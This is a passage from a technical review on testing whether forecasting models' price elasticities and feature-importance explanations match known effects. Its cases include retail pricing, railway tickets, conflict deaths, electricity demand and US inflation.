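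Sparseness and complexity scores improve when an explanation concentrates the credit on a few inputs. Noise often improves both scores because it inflates one curve by chance. Infidelity compares the credit given to each input with the model's response to small random changes in the inputs. It usually gave worse scores to curves with added noise, but it gave better scores to shuffled curves than to the originals about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to its dependence on the size of the effects, because shuffling a curve keeps all its heights but assigns them to the wrong input values.

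## Tests of predicted price responses against known effects

Researchers have checked the elasticities of forecasting models more directly for price than for any other driver. The check needs an estimate of the real effect from a source other than the model, such as a price experiment or a simulation in which the researchers set the effect themselves. Ordinary sales records can sometimes provide this estimate too.

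### Sudden price changes on a railway

In 2024 Crasson and colleagues fitted boosted trees and a modified Temporal Fusion Transformer to daily ticket sales for about 300,000 trains. They compared each model's forecast at the price charged with its forecast at the next higher price. At the higher price, the boosted trees forecast higher demand for 13% of the test trains and the transformer for 28%.

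They used regression discontinuity to measure the size of the errors as well as the sign. When a train's price changed, they fitted one line to its daily sales before the change and another to its sales afterwards, giving the most weight to the days nearest the change. The jump between the two lines is the estimated effect of the new price. They first subtracted the usual pattern for each day of the week, so that normal Friday sales weren't attributed to a price rise on a Friday. About 70% of the price changes had at least three days at a constant price on each side, which was the minimum for an estimate.

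This benchmark doesn't need a record of every confounder, but it assumes that demand would have continued smoothly if the price had stayed the same. That assumption fails if staff raise a price on the day travellers learn of a concert. Each estimate is also noisy because it uses only a few days of sales.

Orthogonal learning, which relates the unexpected part of sales to the unexpected part of the price, made the forecasts slightly worse but brought the price effects closer to the benchmark:

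| Model | Forecast error (RMSE) | Error in price effect (RMSE) | Error in price effect (mean absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.687 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| Transformer | 0.704 | 0.191 | 0.126 |
| Orthogonal transformer, separate effect for each price step | 0.719 | 0.182 | 0.124 |
| Orthogonal transformer, straight-line price effect | 0.722 | 0.122 | 0.127 |

With a straight-line price effect, the RMSE fell by 36% but the mean absolute error didn't improve, so the gain probably came from avoiding a few very large errors. With a separate effect for each price step, orthogonal learning reduced the RMSE by only 5%. Crasson and colleagues didn't test a straight-line effect without orthogonal learning, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 36% reduction. The boosted trees got the sign wrong for fewer trains than the ordinary transformer, but their price effects were further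 from the benchmark.

### The direction of price effects in supermarket sales

Hong and colleagues made a broader comparison in November 2026, starting with real sales from Dominick's Finer Foods, a Chicago supermarket chain. The data cover 60 snack crackers and 60 breakfast cereals in just over 80 stores. They tested LightGBM, a program for boosted trees; Chronos-2, which is pretrained on time series; and TabPFN, TabICLv2 and TabFM, which are pretrained on tables. They also tested double machine learning, an econometric method that subtracts predictions from sales and prices as orthogonal learning does.

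Because nobody knows what the stores would have sold at prices they never charged, Hong and colleagues checked only the direction of the response. They raised prices by 10% and counted the rows (each one product in one store in one week) on which the forecast fell. The forecast error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by total sales.

| Model | Crackers: forecast error | Crackers: right direction | Cereals: forecast error | Cereals: right direction |
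|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.368 | 83.4% | 0.499 | 94.2% |
| TabPFN | 0.383 | 84.4% | 0.380 | 78.8% |
| LightGBM | 0.389 | 91.5% | 0.367 | 83.8% |
| TabICLv2 | 0.437 | 85.2% | 0.413 | 89.2% |
| Double machine learning | 0.463 | 100% | 0.442 | 100% |
| TabFM | 0.484 | 84.4% | 0.494 | 86.9% |

An analyst can't infer a model's accuracy on the direction of price effects from its forecast accuracy, or the reverse. LightGBM forecast cereal sales best but got the direction right on only 83.8% of rows. On 13.4% it predicted that a higher price would raise sales. On the other 2.8% its forecast didn't change, which can happen because boosted trees respond in steps, and Hong and colleagues counted these rows as failures. Chronos-2 was the best forecaster of cracker sales and the worst on direction. For cereals it was the worst forecaster but came second on direction, behind double machine learning.

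Double machine learning scored 100% because a shared estimate had the right sign in each category, which is weaker evidence than thousands of separate correct answers would be. The method estimates one effect of a product's own discount for all the products in a category, and another for the average discount on competing products. A price rise reduces a product's own discount, so that part of the forecast moves in the same direction on every row. When a whole brand becomes more expensive, the second effect also changes the forecast, but evidently it was never strong enough to reverse the result.

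An ordinary regression with one price coefficient of −3 would also score 100% if the true elasticity were −2, so the test can't show whether double machine learning removed the confounding. The flexible models produce a separate response for every row, and noise alone can push some of those responses above zero.

Flexible models can be much worse at predicting the direction of price responses than LightGBM was here. Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, tested a neural network that updates a summary of each product week by week under the planned prices and promotions. In six Dominick's categories, he cut the planned prices in steps of up to 30%. Between 29% and 83% of the steps to a deeper cut lowered the sales forecast, although the network forecast sales accurately at the prices stores had charged.

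### More data from the same pricing

A simulation can test the size of a predicted price response as well as its direction. In the tissue simulation of Hong and colleagues, a 1% rise in the regular price lowers sales by 1.8% on average, and a discount has 1.4 times the effect of an equal cut in the regular price. Each dataset has two versions with the same random draws. Discounts are deeper when hidden demand is high in the confounded version, and are unrelated to hidden demand in the other.

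Hong and colleagues raised and lowered the discounted prices of single products and whole brands by 10%, in 32 combinations. Their counterfactual error compares the percentage response in the forecast with the true one. Suppose a price rise cuts true sales from 100 boxes to 80, while the forecast falls from 60 to 51, or by 15%. A 15% fall from the true starting point of 100 gives 85 boxes, which is 5 too many, so the error is 5/80, or about 0.06. The forecast's low starting point adds to the forecast error but does not affect the counterfactual error.

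A model that predicts no response to price has a counterfactual error of 0.144 with confounding and 0.168 without it. Even the true demand equation has an error of 0.042, because the recorded prices are rounded to end in 9 cents.

The amount of data ranged from 100 to 102,340 store-weeks, where a store-week is one store's sales in one week. Not every model can handle the largest amounts. More data generally reduced the forecast error, with or without confounding. It also generally reduced the counterfactual error when there was no confounding, but with confounding that error stayed flat or rose for every model except double machine learning. The formula for the confounded slope implies this pattern.

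At the largest amount of data each model used, confounding increased counterfactual error most for LightGBM and TabPFN. As a share of the no-response error, LightGBM's error rose from 39% without confounding to 64% with it, and TabPFN's rose from 31% to 65%. Chronos-2's error was 58% and TabFM's about 43%, both with and without confounding. Chronos-2 forecasts each series separately and TabFM accepts only 400 store-weeks, so other errors in their price responses may have masked the effect of confounding.

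### How instruments help, and how they do harm

An instrument is a recorded quantity that changes the price, is unrelated to hidden demand, and affects sales only through the price. The simulation has two instruments, the product's supply cost to the chain when it last set the regular price and a random number that sets the depth of each promotion. Suppose that when the supply cost is high, the logarithm of the price is on average 0.1 higher than when it is low, and the logarithm of sales is 0.2 lower. The elasticity is then −0.2 / 0.1 = −2. Hidden demand does not affect the comparison because it is the same, on average, whether the cost is high or low.

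Double machine learning uses instruments directly. For the other models, Hong and colleagues tried adding either the instruments themselves or control-function residuals to the inputs. They calculated each residual by predicting the price from the instruments and other recorded inputs, then subtracting the prediction from the actual price. The residual contains the part of the price that responds to hidden demand, so a model can use it as a stand-in for that demand.

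The shop example shows why the choice matters. Let ξ again be hidden demand, and let every price change unrelated to demand come from a recorded supply cost, c, on a logarithmic scale:

log q = −2 log p + ξ + ε

log p = c − 0.3ξ

If c has a variance of 0.21 and ξ a variance of 1, a model that uses only the price learns a slope of −3, as it did earlier. The residual is r = log p − c = −0.3ξ, so hidden demand equals −r / 0.3. Substituting this into the sales equation gives

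log q = −2 log p − 3.33r + ε

The price coefficient is now correct. If the model receives the cost itself, substituting r = log p − c gives

log q = −5.33 log p + 3.33c + ε

Both equations make the same forecasts. But a 10% price rise lowers the forecast by 17% if the analyst holds the residual fixed, and by 40% if they hold the cost fixed. When the cost stays the same, only a fall in hidden demand can raise the price in this shop, so the 40% combines the effect of weak demand with the effect of the price.

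The same thing happened in the confounded simulation:

| Model | Forecast error: no instruments | Forecast error: residuals | Forecast error: raw instruments | Counterfactual error: no instruments | Counterfactual error: residuals | Counterfactual error: raw instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.306 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.153 |
| TabPFN | 0.353 | 0.325 | 0.329 | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.193 |
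| TabICLv2 | 0.409 | 0.381 | 0.354 | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.179 |
| TabFM | 0.411 | 0.365 | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.123 |
| CCPFN | 0.415 | 0.389 | 0.407 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.128 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.358 | 0.344 | 0.393 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.088 |

Adding raw instruments increased the counterfactual error of every model. LightGBM, TabPFN and TabICLv2 then had larger errors than a model that predicts no response. Yet their forecasts improved, so an analyst who chose inputs by forecast error would have added the raw instruments and made the predicted price responses less accurate.

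With confounding, residuals reduced the counterfactual error of every model except CCPFN, though only slightly for TabFM and Chronos-2. CCPFN is pretrained to estimate causal effects, but on examples whose inputs include every confounder. Without confounding, residuals had little to correct. They left LightGBM's error at 0.066 and raised Chronos-2's from 0.097 to 0.108.

Double machine learning had the lowest counterfactual error in both versions, 0.046 with confounding and 0.048 without. This is close to the floor of 0.042, but the test suits the method well because, like the simulator, it works with the logarithm of sales and treats regular prices and discounts separately. The simulated instruments are also valid by design. A real supply cost may not be a valid instrument, for example if suppliers charge more when they expect strong demand.

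### Whether pretrained models use a driver at all

A pretrained model can miss a driver's effect even without confounding. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026) tested this with very simple relationships in *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, a workshop paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference. TabPFN-TS is a version of TabPFN for time series.

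In the easiest test, the driver was an exact copy of the outcome, including its future values. With 1,344 hours of electricity data and a forecast of the next 336 hours, adding the copy cut Chronos-2's normalised squared error from 0.204 to 0.009 and TabPFN-TS's from 0.237 to 0.006. With only 24 hours of history and a 24-hour forecast, the errors were still 1.03 and 0.81, although copying the driver would have given a perfect forecast.

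In a harder test, the outcome was the square root of road traffic, plus electricity use, minus the square of solar power. Both models received all three drivers for the whole forecast period. Adding them reduced the error of TabPFN-TS from 0.238 to 0.0008 but slightly increased that of Chronos-2, from 0.188 to 0.194. Their combined ablation importance in Chronos-2 would therefore be about zero, although together they determine the outcome exactly.

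Chronos-2 does respond to some drivers. In the simulated tissue sales, its counterfactual error was well below the error from predicting no response. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) suggests that timing matters. It reports that Chronos-2 forecast almost perfectly when given a copy of the outcome's future values, but failed to use a driver that led the outcome when given only the driver's past values.

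TabPFN-TS has a different weakness, which is handling drivers with a steady upward trend. In *From Tables to Time* (2025), most of ten kinds of artificial driver improved its forecasts, but this kind barely helped because the future outcomes lay outside the range in the history.

### Shapley values for an injected price effect

Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, tested an explanation of price effects by adding an artificial price effect to the data. In their illustration, a price rise from $10 to $11 reduces an item's daily demand by 10 units. The test used 70 series of Walmart sales, with boosted trees as a stand-in for a large combination of forecasting models. After they retrained the stand-in on the altered data, its Shapley values for price had a correlation of 0.961 with the added effects.

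This is good evidence that the values follow the direction and relative size of the effects, but correlation doesn't measure absolute size. If every Shapley value were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1, and Zhao and Ma note that the two scales in their comparison do differ. They also tested only the stand-in, not the original models.

### Forcing the elasticity to be negative

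Garg, Yaswanth and colleagues (2026), in *Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity*, built a network for Walmart that can't forecast higher sales at a higher price. The price enters near the end of the network, through a layer that gives it only zero or negative weights, and later functions preserve the direction of the change. They added this constraint because lower prices often don't coincide with higher sales in Walmart's records, so an unconstrained model frequently produces positive elasticities.

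Garg and colleagues compared the network's elasticities with known values for a sample of items. The mean absolute error was 0.36, against 0.42 for boosted trees with the same kind of constraint and 0.43 for double machine learning without one. They don't explain how they obtained the known values. If these came from past price changes in the same records, confounding could affect them too. They also argue that better demand forecasts lead to more reliable elasticities, but the results of Hong and colleagues contradict this.

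A sign constraint changes an estimate only when the estimate has the wrong sign. In the earlier example of four shops with a true elasticity of −2, the fitted slopes were −2, −3, −1 and +1. Requiring a slope of zero or below would move the last to 0 and leave the others unchanged, so the three wrong slopes would still be wrong. For the last shop, the model would forecast no change in sales after a 10% price rise, when real sales would fall by 17%.

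Companies also check the sign of estimated elasticities after fitting a model. According to *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026), analysts confirm that the elasticities are negative and compare their size with estimates from earlier pricing cycles and with managers' expectations. This can catch absurd values, but managers who learned from the same confounded sales data may expect the same wrong size.

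More detailed rules can help a model predict the size of a price response. In *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (2026), Iyer simulated stores in which the benefit of deeper discounts gradually flattens, then tested prices and promotions absent from the training data. His neural network misjudged the change in sales by a factor of about 4 on average. He then identified the regular prices for the network and added three rules: sales can't fall as a discount deepens, the gain may flatten, and a lasting price change has its own elasticity. The typical error fell to a factor of 1.3.

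LightGBM with a recorded regular price and sign constraints was still wrong by a factor of 1.8. It predicted 3.5 times the true gain from a 10% cut in the regular price. A simple log-linear model with the shape rules was the most accurate, wrong by a factor of 1.2, because its curve could match the simulated one. When Iyer simulated a response that the rules couldn't reproduce, the neural network with rules beat the log-linear model in 36 of 40 simulated worlds.

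The gains on real data were smaller. One test used breakfast-food sales and left price cuts of more than 30% out of the training data. On those cuts, the rules lowered the network's forecast error from 0.63 to 0.56, but LightGBM had an error of 0.53 without any rules. The rules didn't help with lasting changes in regular prices.

### When the sign is right and the size is wrong

The largest gap between estimates with the same sign comes from an experiment. *Observational price variation in scanner data does not reproduce experimental price elasticities* (Bray, Stamatopoulos and Sanders, 2024) compared 82 stores of a Midwestern grocery chain that charged experimental prices with 34 that priced as usual. The experiment lasted 35 weeks and generated 389,890 prices. The average elasticity was −0.34 in the experimental stores, but −1.97 when estimated from ordinary price changes in the other stores.

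Both numbers are negative, but they lead to opposite decisions. With an elasticity of −0.34, a 10% price rise cuts sales by 3% and raises revenue by 6%. With −1.97, it cuts sales by 17% and revenue by 9%. Bray and colleagues couldn't eliminate the difference by controlling for promotions or by using wholesale prices and other costs as instruments, so instruments that work in a simulation may not work in real stores.

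In a published evaluation of Bray and colleagues, a reviewer named Roemheld objects that the experimental elasticity of −0.34 implies far larger profit opportunities than grocery margins suggest. If the elasticity stayed at that level, every further price rise would increase revenue while reducing the number of goods the shop had to buy, which can't continue indefinitely. Another reviewer suggests that part of the gap may come from the assumed shape of the demand curve. But an older experiment at Dominick's supports a small short-term response, as 10% changes in regular prices moved sales by about 3% over 16 weeks.

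One reason for such gaps is that customers respond differently to temporary discounts than to lasting price changes. Iyer simulated stores with an elasticity of −2.5 for discounts and −0.5 for regular prices. When discounts were random, his neural network gave an elasticity of about −2.4 for a lasting change, nearly five times the true figure. LightGBM, which also received recent prices, gave −0.64. Both estimates had the right sign, but the network had applied the response to discounts to a lasting price change.

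When the simulated stores planned promotions for weeks of strong demand, the network overstated the extra sales from discounts and promotions by 33 to 40%, and LightGBM by 26%. The forecasts matched total sales in promoted weeks to within about 6%, and the two models largely agreed. Neither checking the forecasts against actual sales nor comparing the models could reveal the error, because both models had learned it from the same records.

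Errors in the size of an estimated effect matter more for some decisions than for others. Iyer's network still ranked the promotions well enough that choosing the better half by its estimates captured more than 99% of the extra sales from the best possible choice. But its errors on individual promotions added up to 44 to 48% of the true extra sales, so a shop that ordered stock to match the estimates would have bought far too much in many weeks.

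In *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026), Birr, Huelden and colleagues examine how errors in elasticity affect profit and revenue at the online fashion retailer Zalando, whose boosted trees can't forecast lower demand at a deeper discount. They simulated pricing with two versions of the model that forecast about equally well, one with a median elasticity 9% too small and the other 8% too large. With prices chosen to maximise long-term profit, both versions came within 0.04% of the profit possible with perfect knowledge of demand. But revenue was harder to predict. The version with the smaller elasticity predicted 7% more revenue than perfect knowledge would have earned, but earned 11% less.

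## Applied studies of conflict, electricity demand and inflation

A shop can check a predicted price response by changing its price, but researchers can't cause a drought to check a forecast of war deaths. Those who explain conflict forecasts therefore mostly ask whether the important inputs make sense. This test is weak because people can think of a reason for almost any list of inputs. A single applied study can't prove that an input has a real effect, but it can refute an interpretation if its figures contradict each other or findings from separate research.

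DynAttn, the neural network for conflict deaths, is the most detailed example. Iacus and colleagues used data from a forecasting competition organised by the Canadian government. The data give monthly deaths from January 1990 to July 2025 for 191 countries and for 13,110 cells (squares of land about 50 km across) in Africa and part of the Middle East. They cover fighting that involves a state, fighting between non-state groups, and one-sided attacks on civilians. In the test period, the last 12 months, 77 countries but only 8.9% of the cells had any deaths.

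Because every country and cell has its own model, each model learns only from changes over time in one place. This limits what the gates can show about slow-moving conditions. An input that barely changes, such as a cell's distance from the capital, can't improve the forecast, so the penalty pushes its gate towards zero. Poverty could explain why one area has more war than another and still get a low gate in both areas' models.

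Iacus and colleagues conclude that structural variables such as population, land use and economic activity add little to forecasts up to a year ahead once a model has data on recent violence. They say these conditions may still matter for the long-run origins of conflict. But the low gates on these variables result partly from the study's design, since no model compares poor places with rich ones.

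### Gates in four conflict regions

Iacus and colleagues selected cells with more than 100 deaths in four regions and averaged their gates. The regions are Central/East Africa (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Burundi), the Sahel (Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali), the Middle East (Israel, Lebanon and Syria) and the Horn of Africa (Sudan, Ethiopia and Somalia).

| Region | Highest conflict-history gate | Highest climate gate | Climate inputs among the ten highest gates | Role given to climate |
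|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central/East Africa | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | "Conditional amplifier" |
| Middle East | 0.31 | 0.23 | 1 | "Contextual modifier" |
| Sahel | 0.29 | 0.25 | 4 | "Primary driver" |
| Horn of Africa | 0.41 | 0.30 | 5 | "Core driver" |

In Central/East Africa, Iacus and colleagues report gates of 0.35 to 0.50 for conflict history, 0.20 to 0.32 for climate and 0.00 to 0.13 for structural variables. Some gates in their full list fall outside these ranges. Only seven conflict-history inputs reach 0.35, while many others are around 0.3, as some climate inputs are, and three are at or below 0.002. The value of agricultural output, a structural variable, has a gate of 0.36, higher than that of any climate input.

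In the Sahel, the leading conflict-history gates are about 0.18 to 0.29, and climate is called a primary driver there because several climate gates are of similar size. Yet the largest climate gate is higher in Central/East Africa, where climate is described as only an amplifier. Comparing gate sizes between regions is not very informative, because larger weights later in the model can offset a smaller gate.

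Comparing climate with conflict history inside each region doesn't separate the two roles either. The highest climate gate is 74% of the highest conflict-history gate both in the Middle East, where climate is labelled a "modifier", and in the Horn of Africa, where it is labelled a "core driver". The number of climate inputs among the top ten fits the labels better, but in both the Sahel and the Horn one of these inputs only marks the growing season. It doesn't show whether there is a drought, and fighting may follow the seasons for other reasons, such as the state of the roads.

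### Is climate an amplifier or a driver?

An amplifier raises the number of deaths where there is already violence, while an independent driver can raise it anywhere. The difference depends on how two inputs interact, but a gate scales only one input as it enters the model. Iacus and colleagues write that climate contributes mainly "after conditioning on recent conflict dynamics", although the gates apply to all the inputs at once. The sizes of the gates don't show whether the model uses drought differently in violent and quiet months.

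An analyst could find out by making the drought inputs worse in quiet months and violent months separately. Suppose that two models respond as follows:

| Role of drought in the model | Forecast deaths in a quiet month | Forecast deaths in a violent month |
|---|---|---|
| Independent driver | 1 → 11 | 50 → 60 |
| Amplifier | 1 → 1.2 | 50 → 60 |

Both models could have the same gate for drought, and they respond identically in violent months, so the analyst has to compare them in quiet ones. The comparison should use numbers of deaths as well as percentages. The amplifier raises the forecast by 20% in both violent and quiet months, so someone looking only at elasticities might conclude that drought has the same effect everywhere.

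Even this test would describe only the model. Iacus and colleagues warn readers not to confuse predictive relevance with causal importance, but they don't always avoid this themselves. They write that rainfall deficits and droughts in the Sahel "directly shape mobility, resource competition, and civilian exposure", which is a causal claim that the gates can't support.

Michelini (2025), in *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk*, studied the causal question more directly. The study covers 1991 to 2015 and uses the same source of data on conflict deaths. It defines a drought as a moisture index at least one standard deviation below normal for the place and season. Because the index depends only on the weather, political and economic conditions can't easily confound its relationship with conflict.

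Michelini considered 66 social, political and geographic conditions that might change the effect of drought. Michelini repeated the analysis for eight world regions, three types of conflict, and several cell sizes and lengths of time, so that the results would not depend on one convenient choice of data. Drought played a limited role overall, and only one condition, the risk of conflict that existed without the drought, consistently changed its effect on the number of deaths.

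This result supports the general idea that the effect of drought depends on existing danger, but not that drought is a primary driver. It doesn't establish what has happened in the Sahel since 2015. It is still a useful example of evidence that drought amplifies risk, because the statistical model includes an explicit interaction between drought and existing risk.

Predictive studies also give little reason to treat climate as a leading input. An earlier paper by Michelini, Šedová and colleagues (2023) gives its result in its title, *Extreme weather impacts do not improve conflict predictions in Africa*. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports record accuracy on an established test for cells in Africa and the Middle East, using only past conflict as input. Extreme weather could still cause deaths in ways these studies would miss, for example by starting fighting that then shows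 up in the conflict history.

The finding that recent violence predicts future violence has much better support. A conflict-history input has the highest gate in all four regions, although the models are separate. Using very different methods, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) also found in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* that models using only recent outcomes consistently match or beat more complex ones.

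### Life expectancy in Ukraine and child stunting in Rwanda

Iacus and colleagues find three groups of countries. In the first, which includes Russia, Sudan and Israel, the main inputs are past deaths at various lags. In the second, which includes Ukraine, Mexico and Rwanda, the main inputs are more varied. In the third, almost all the gates are close to zero. This group includes peaceful countries such as Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which have hardly any deaths to predict, so their near-zero gates are not evidence about what causes conflict.

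For the first group, Iacus and colleagues note that few of the scaled elasticities are close to 1. They infer that each country's deaths depend on a specific lag. But the scaling alone gives each country's top input a scaled elasticity of 1 or −1. Deaths five and six months ago are also likely to be strongly correlated, so which of them has the larger elasticity may be more or less a matter of chance. Refitting the model with different random starting values would show whether the same lag has the largest elasticity each time.

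Ukraine's strongest elasticity is for life expectancy at birth. War deaths lower life expectancy, but a change in life expectancy seems unlikely to quickly alter the number of war deaths. The model may therefore be using low life expectancy as a sign that the country has been at war, much as it uses past deaths.

Life expectancy could also be a proxy for the time period. The World Bank publishes one figure a year, and Ukraine's model is trained only on data from Ukraine, where deaths rose enormously after the full-scale Russian invasion in 2022. Any slow-moving series that reached unusual values around then could help separate the war years from the others. Refitting the model with the calendar year as an extra input would be a simple check. If most of the elasticity shifted from life expectancy to the year, life expectancy was probably a proxy.

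Even the direction of the response is uncertain. Iacus and colleagues don't say in the text whether the elasticity is positive or negative, and the 10% shock in their printed formula lowers a below-average value further. If life expectancy has a mean of 70 years and a standard deviation of 2, and is now 66, the shock lowers it to 65.6 years. A 10% rise in the original figure would give 72.6 years.

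For Rwanda, four inputs have an ablation importance above 0.4: three measures of past deaths and the share of children whose growth is stunted. These scores come from the chart scaled to the top input, so a score of 0.4 means that removing the input raises the squared error 40% as much as removing the top input does. Iacus and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a 40% rise in the error. The rise would be 2% if removing the top input raised the error by 5%, and 400% if it raised the error by 1,000%.

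The two measures also give different results for Rwanda. The efficiency of industrial water use has the strongest elasticity but isn't among the four inputs with high ablation scores. This can happen because an input can change the forecast a lot without making it more accurate. Which input a reader takes to be "the main driver in Rwanda" therefore depends on whether they look at the elasticity chart or the ablation chart.

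### How DynENet's drivers compare

DynAttn developed from a linear model called DynENet, which should be easier to interpret. Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022) used DynENet in *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* to forecast changes in the logarithm of conflict deaths in African countries two to seven months ahead. For each country and horizon, the model selects from 753 inputs by setting the coefficients of unhelpful ones to zero. A reader could then see from the remaining coefficients which inputs raise or lower the forecast.

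Attinà and colleagues rank the drivers by their importance in a random forest fitted to the selected inputs, rather than by these coefficients. The selection comes from the transparent model, but the ranking describes a second, flexible model that did not make the forecasts. Random-forest importance also has no sign, so the ranking omits the direction of each effect, which the linear coefficients would have shown.

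For Nigeria, DynENet kept 48 inputs, including 31 World Bank economic and social indicators and 12 variables describing the political system. Attinà and colleagues conclude that structural variables were the main drivers of conflict deaths there. However, DynAttn gave structural variables a minimal role in the Sahel cells, which include parts of Nigeria.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. DynENet forecasts the change in deaths rather than their number. If deaths stayed at last month's level, past deaths would predict the number perfectly, but the change would always be zero, leaving nothing to explain. DynENet also works with whole countries rather than cells.

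The count of selected inputs also depends on what was available. World Bank and political indicators made up 492 of the 753 candidates, so picking 48 at random would have given about 31 of them. DynENet picked 43, which is more than chance would suggest but much less striking than "43 out of 48" sounds. Correlated inputs raise the count further, because the elastic net tends to keep every input in a correlated group, whereas LASSO, which penalises only the sum of the absolute coefficients, tends to keep one. Attinà and colleagues see this as an advantage of the elastic net, because it doesn't hide a relevant variable behind a similar one. However, it also means that ten indicators that all follow Nigeria's economic growth are counted as ten drivers.

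In Rwanda, DynENet used only one input at a time. Until mid-2018 this was a count of contestation events in the news, and afterwards it was mostly past deaths, with a political variable appearing twice. Attinà and colleagues group Rwanda with countries where structural factors and non-violent events predict conflict and past conflict does not, which doesn't fit their description of the years after 2018. Neither account includes water use or child stunting, the inputs that stand out in DynAttn.

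Ten of the 37 inputs selected for the Cameroon model came from a database of news events. At the seven-month horizon, removing the news data lowered the mean squared error from 1.233 to 1.155, about 6%. Attinà and colleagues would keep the data anyway because it enriches the account of what drives the conflict. But if the forecasts improve without these inputs, the model gives little reason to believe the part of the account that relies on them.

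### Electricity demand and domain knowledge

Engineers know much more about what affects electricity demand, so common sense is a better guide there. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, explained forecasts for a grid operator in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The pretrained models Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS forecast hourly demand over the next day from past demand, temperature, sunshine, and an indicator for Sundays and public holidays.

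Hertel and colleagues calculated Shapley values for seven groups of inputs (four periods of past demand and the three drivers). Each explanation requires 2⁷ = 128 forecasts, which take about 5 seconds with Chronos-2 and 6 minutes with TabPFN-TS. Both models can work with a shorter history or without a driver, so the researchers could withhold a group without filling in replacement values. Withholding an input is closer to retraining without it than to shuffling it, because the model infers the relationships again from the remaining inputs.

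Past demand accounted for 89% of the total importance in Chronos-2 and 87% in TabPFN-TS. Holidays accounted for 5 to 6%, temperature for about 4% and sunshine for 3%. Despite their small shares, adding these three drivers cut the mean absolute error by 27% for Chronos-2 and 31% for TabPFN-TS.

The two results are consistent because the Shapley values measure how far each group moves the forecast from a flat baseline, the average demand over roughly the previous year. Past demand accounts for most of the daily rise and fall, which is large but easy to predict. The drivers make smaller corrections on days when the usual pattern fails and the forecast would otherwise be far off.

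Hertel and colleagues then compared the explanations with what experts would expect. Holidays lower the forecast, and the return to work raises it. On cold days, a further drop in temperature raises the forecast, which makes sense in a region with some electric heating. More sunshine lowers it, because homes and businesses with solar panels take less power from the grid. Demand doesn't change the weather, so these patterns are more believable as real effects than the one for life expectancy in Ukraine.

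This check would catch a model that forecasts higher demand on holidays, but not one that responds to temperature twice as strongly as real demand does, because the direction would still look right. It also can't distinguish between different ways of reaching the same forecast. TabPFN-TS uses the holiday indicator to lower its forecasts on ordinary Sundays, while Chronos-2 gets the weekly pattern mostly from past demand, and both fit domain knowledge.

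The explanations were more informative when a forecast went wrong. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas period, Chronos-2 forecast too little demand. The holiday indicator correctly pushed the forecast up, but low demand on the previous day, a public holiday, pulled it down. An engineer could add an input for long holiday periods and measure whether the error falls, which would also test the explanation.

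Hertel and colleagues used a reconstruction of the actual weather instead of weather forecasts, so their accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic, and their estimates of the importance of temperature and sunshine may be too high.

### Inflation with first and revised figures

Economic forecasters face a similar problem because statistical agencies revise many figures after first publishing them. In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) tested whether these revisions affect importance scores. They trained random forests to forecast US consumer price inflation three months ahead from nine inputs, using the figures available at the time in one version and today's revised figures in the other. Both versions forecast the same outcomes.

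The inputs include current inflation in the consumer price index (CPI) and in a second price index, for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). Agyekum and Obese refitted the forests every month and calculated Shapley values for a forecast whose outcome the forest had not yet seen. For comparison, they also did what many studies do and explained one forest on the same data they had used to fit it. The table gives the average size of the Shapley values for four of the inputs, in percentage points of inflation:

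| Input | First figures, new data | Revised figures, new data | First figures, training data | Revised figures, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI inflation | 0.834 | 0.223 | 0.761 | 0.331 |
| PCE inflation | 0.039 | 0.778 | 0.035 | 0.546 |
| Payroll growth | 0.332 | 0.214 | 0.655 | 0.600 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.107 | 0.072 | 0.025 | 0.012 |

On new data, PCE inflation is 20 times as important with revised figures as with initial figures. Forecast accuracy barely differs, with an RMSE of 0.917 for the initial figures and 0.896 for the revised ones. So similar accuracy does not guarantee similar importance scores, though it would take many datasets to learn how often the scores change this much.

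The combined score of the two price indices changes less, from 0.87 with first figures to 1.00 with revised figures. The indices usually move closely together, so a forest can use either, as with the shop's two price columns. Both forests rely mainly on recent inflation, and the large change is in which index they use to measure it.

Agyekum and Obese argue that the first PCE figures are too unreliable to be useful, so the importance of PCE in the revised data is largely an artefact of hindsight. They report that revisions to annual PCE inflation have a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points and reach 11.1 points, which is very large for a measure that is often around 2%. CPI revisions have a standard deviation of only 0.1.

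A change of base year might explain these revisions. When an agency rebases a price index, a value of 120 might become 105 although no price has changed. If a program divides the new 105 by last year's 117 on the old base, the result is a 10% fall in prices, when they really rose by about 3%. For real GDP the error goes the other way, because its level usually rises when the agency restates it in the prices of a later year. First figures would then understate PCE inflation and overstate GDP growth, which is consistent with the signs of the average revisions, +1.4 points for PCE inflation and −1.8 for GDP growth.

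Agyekum and Obese say they used annual growth rates to avoid such jumps, but this works only if both values in each calculation come from the same release. If they don't, the forest correctly ignored the early PCE figures, but those figures were unreliable because of a calculation error rather than ordinary revisions. Recalculating the growth rates within each release would show whether this happened.

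The comparison between new data and training data is also hard to interpret. With first figures, payroll growth is half as important on new data as on training data, while unemployment is four times as important. Overfitting, where a forest learns chance patterns in its training data, may explain some of this difference. But the scores on new data also come from many forests trained on shorter histories, and they leave out the early years. To isolate overfitting, an analyst would have to measure importance in the same forests on both their training months and the months that follow.

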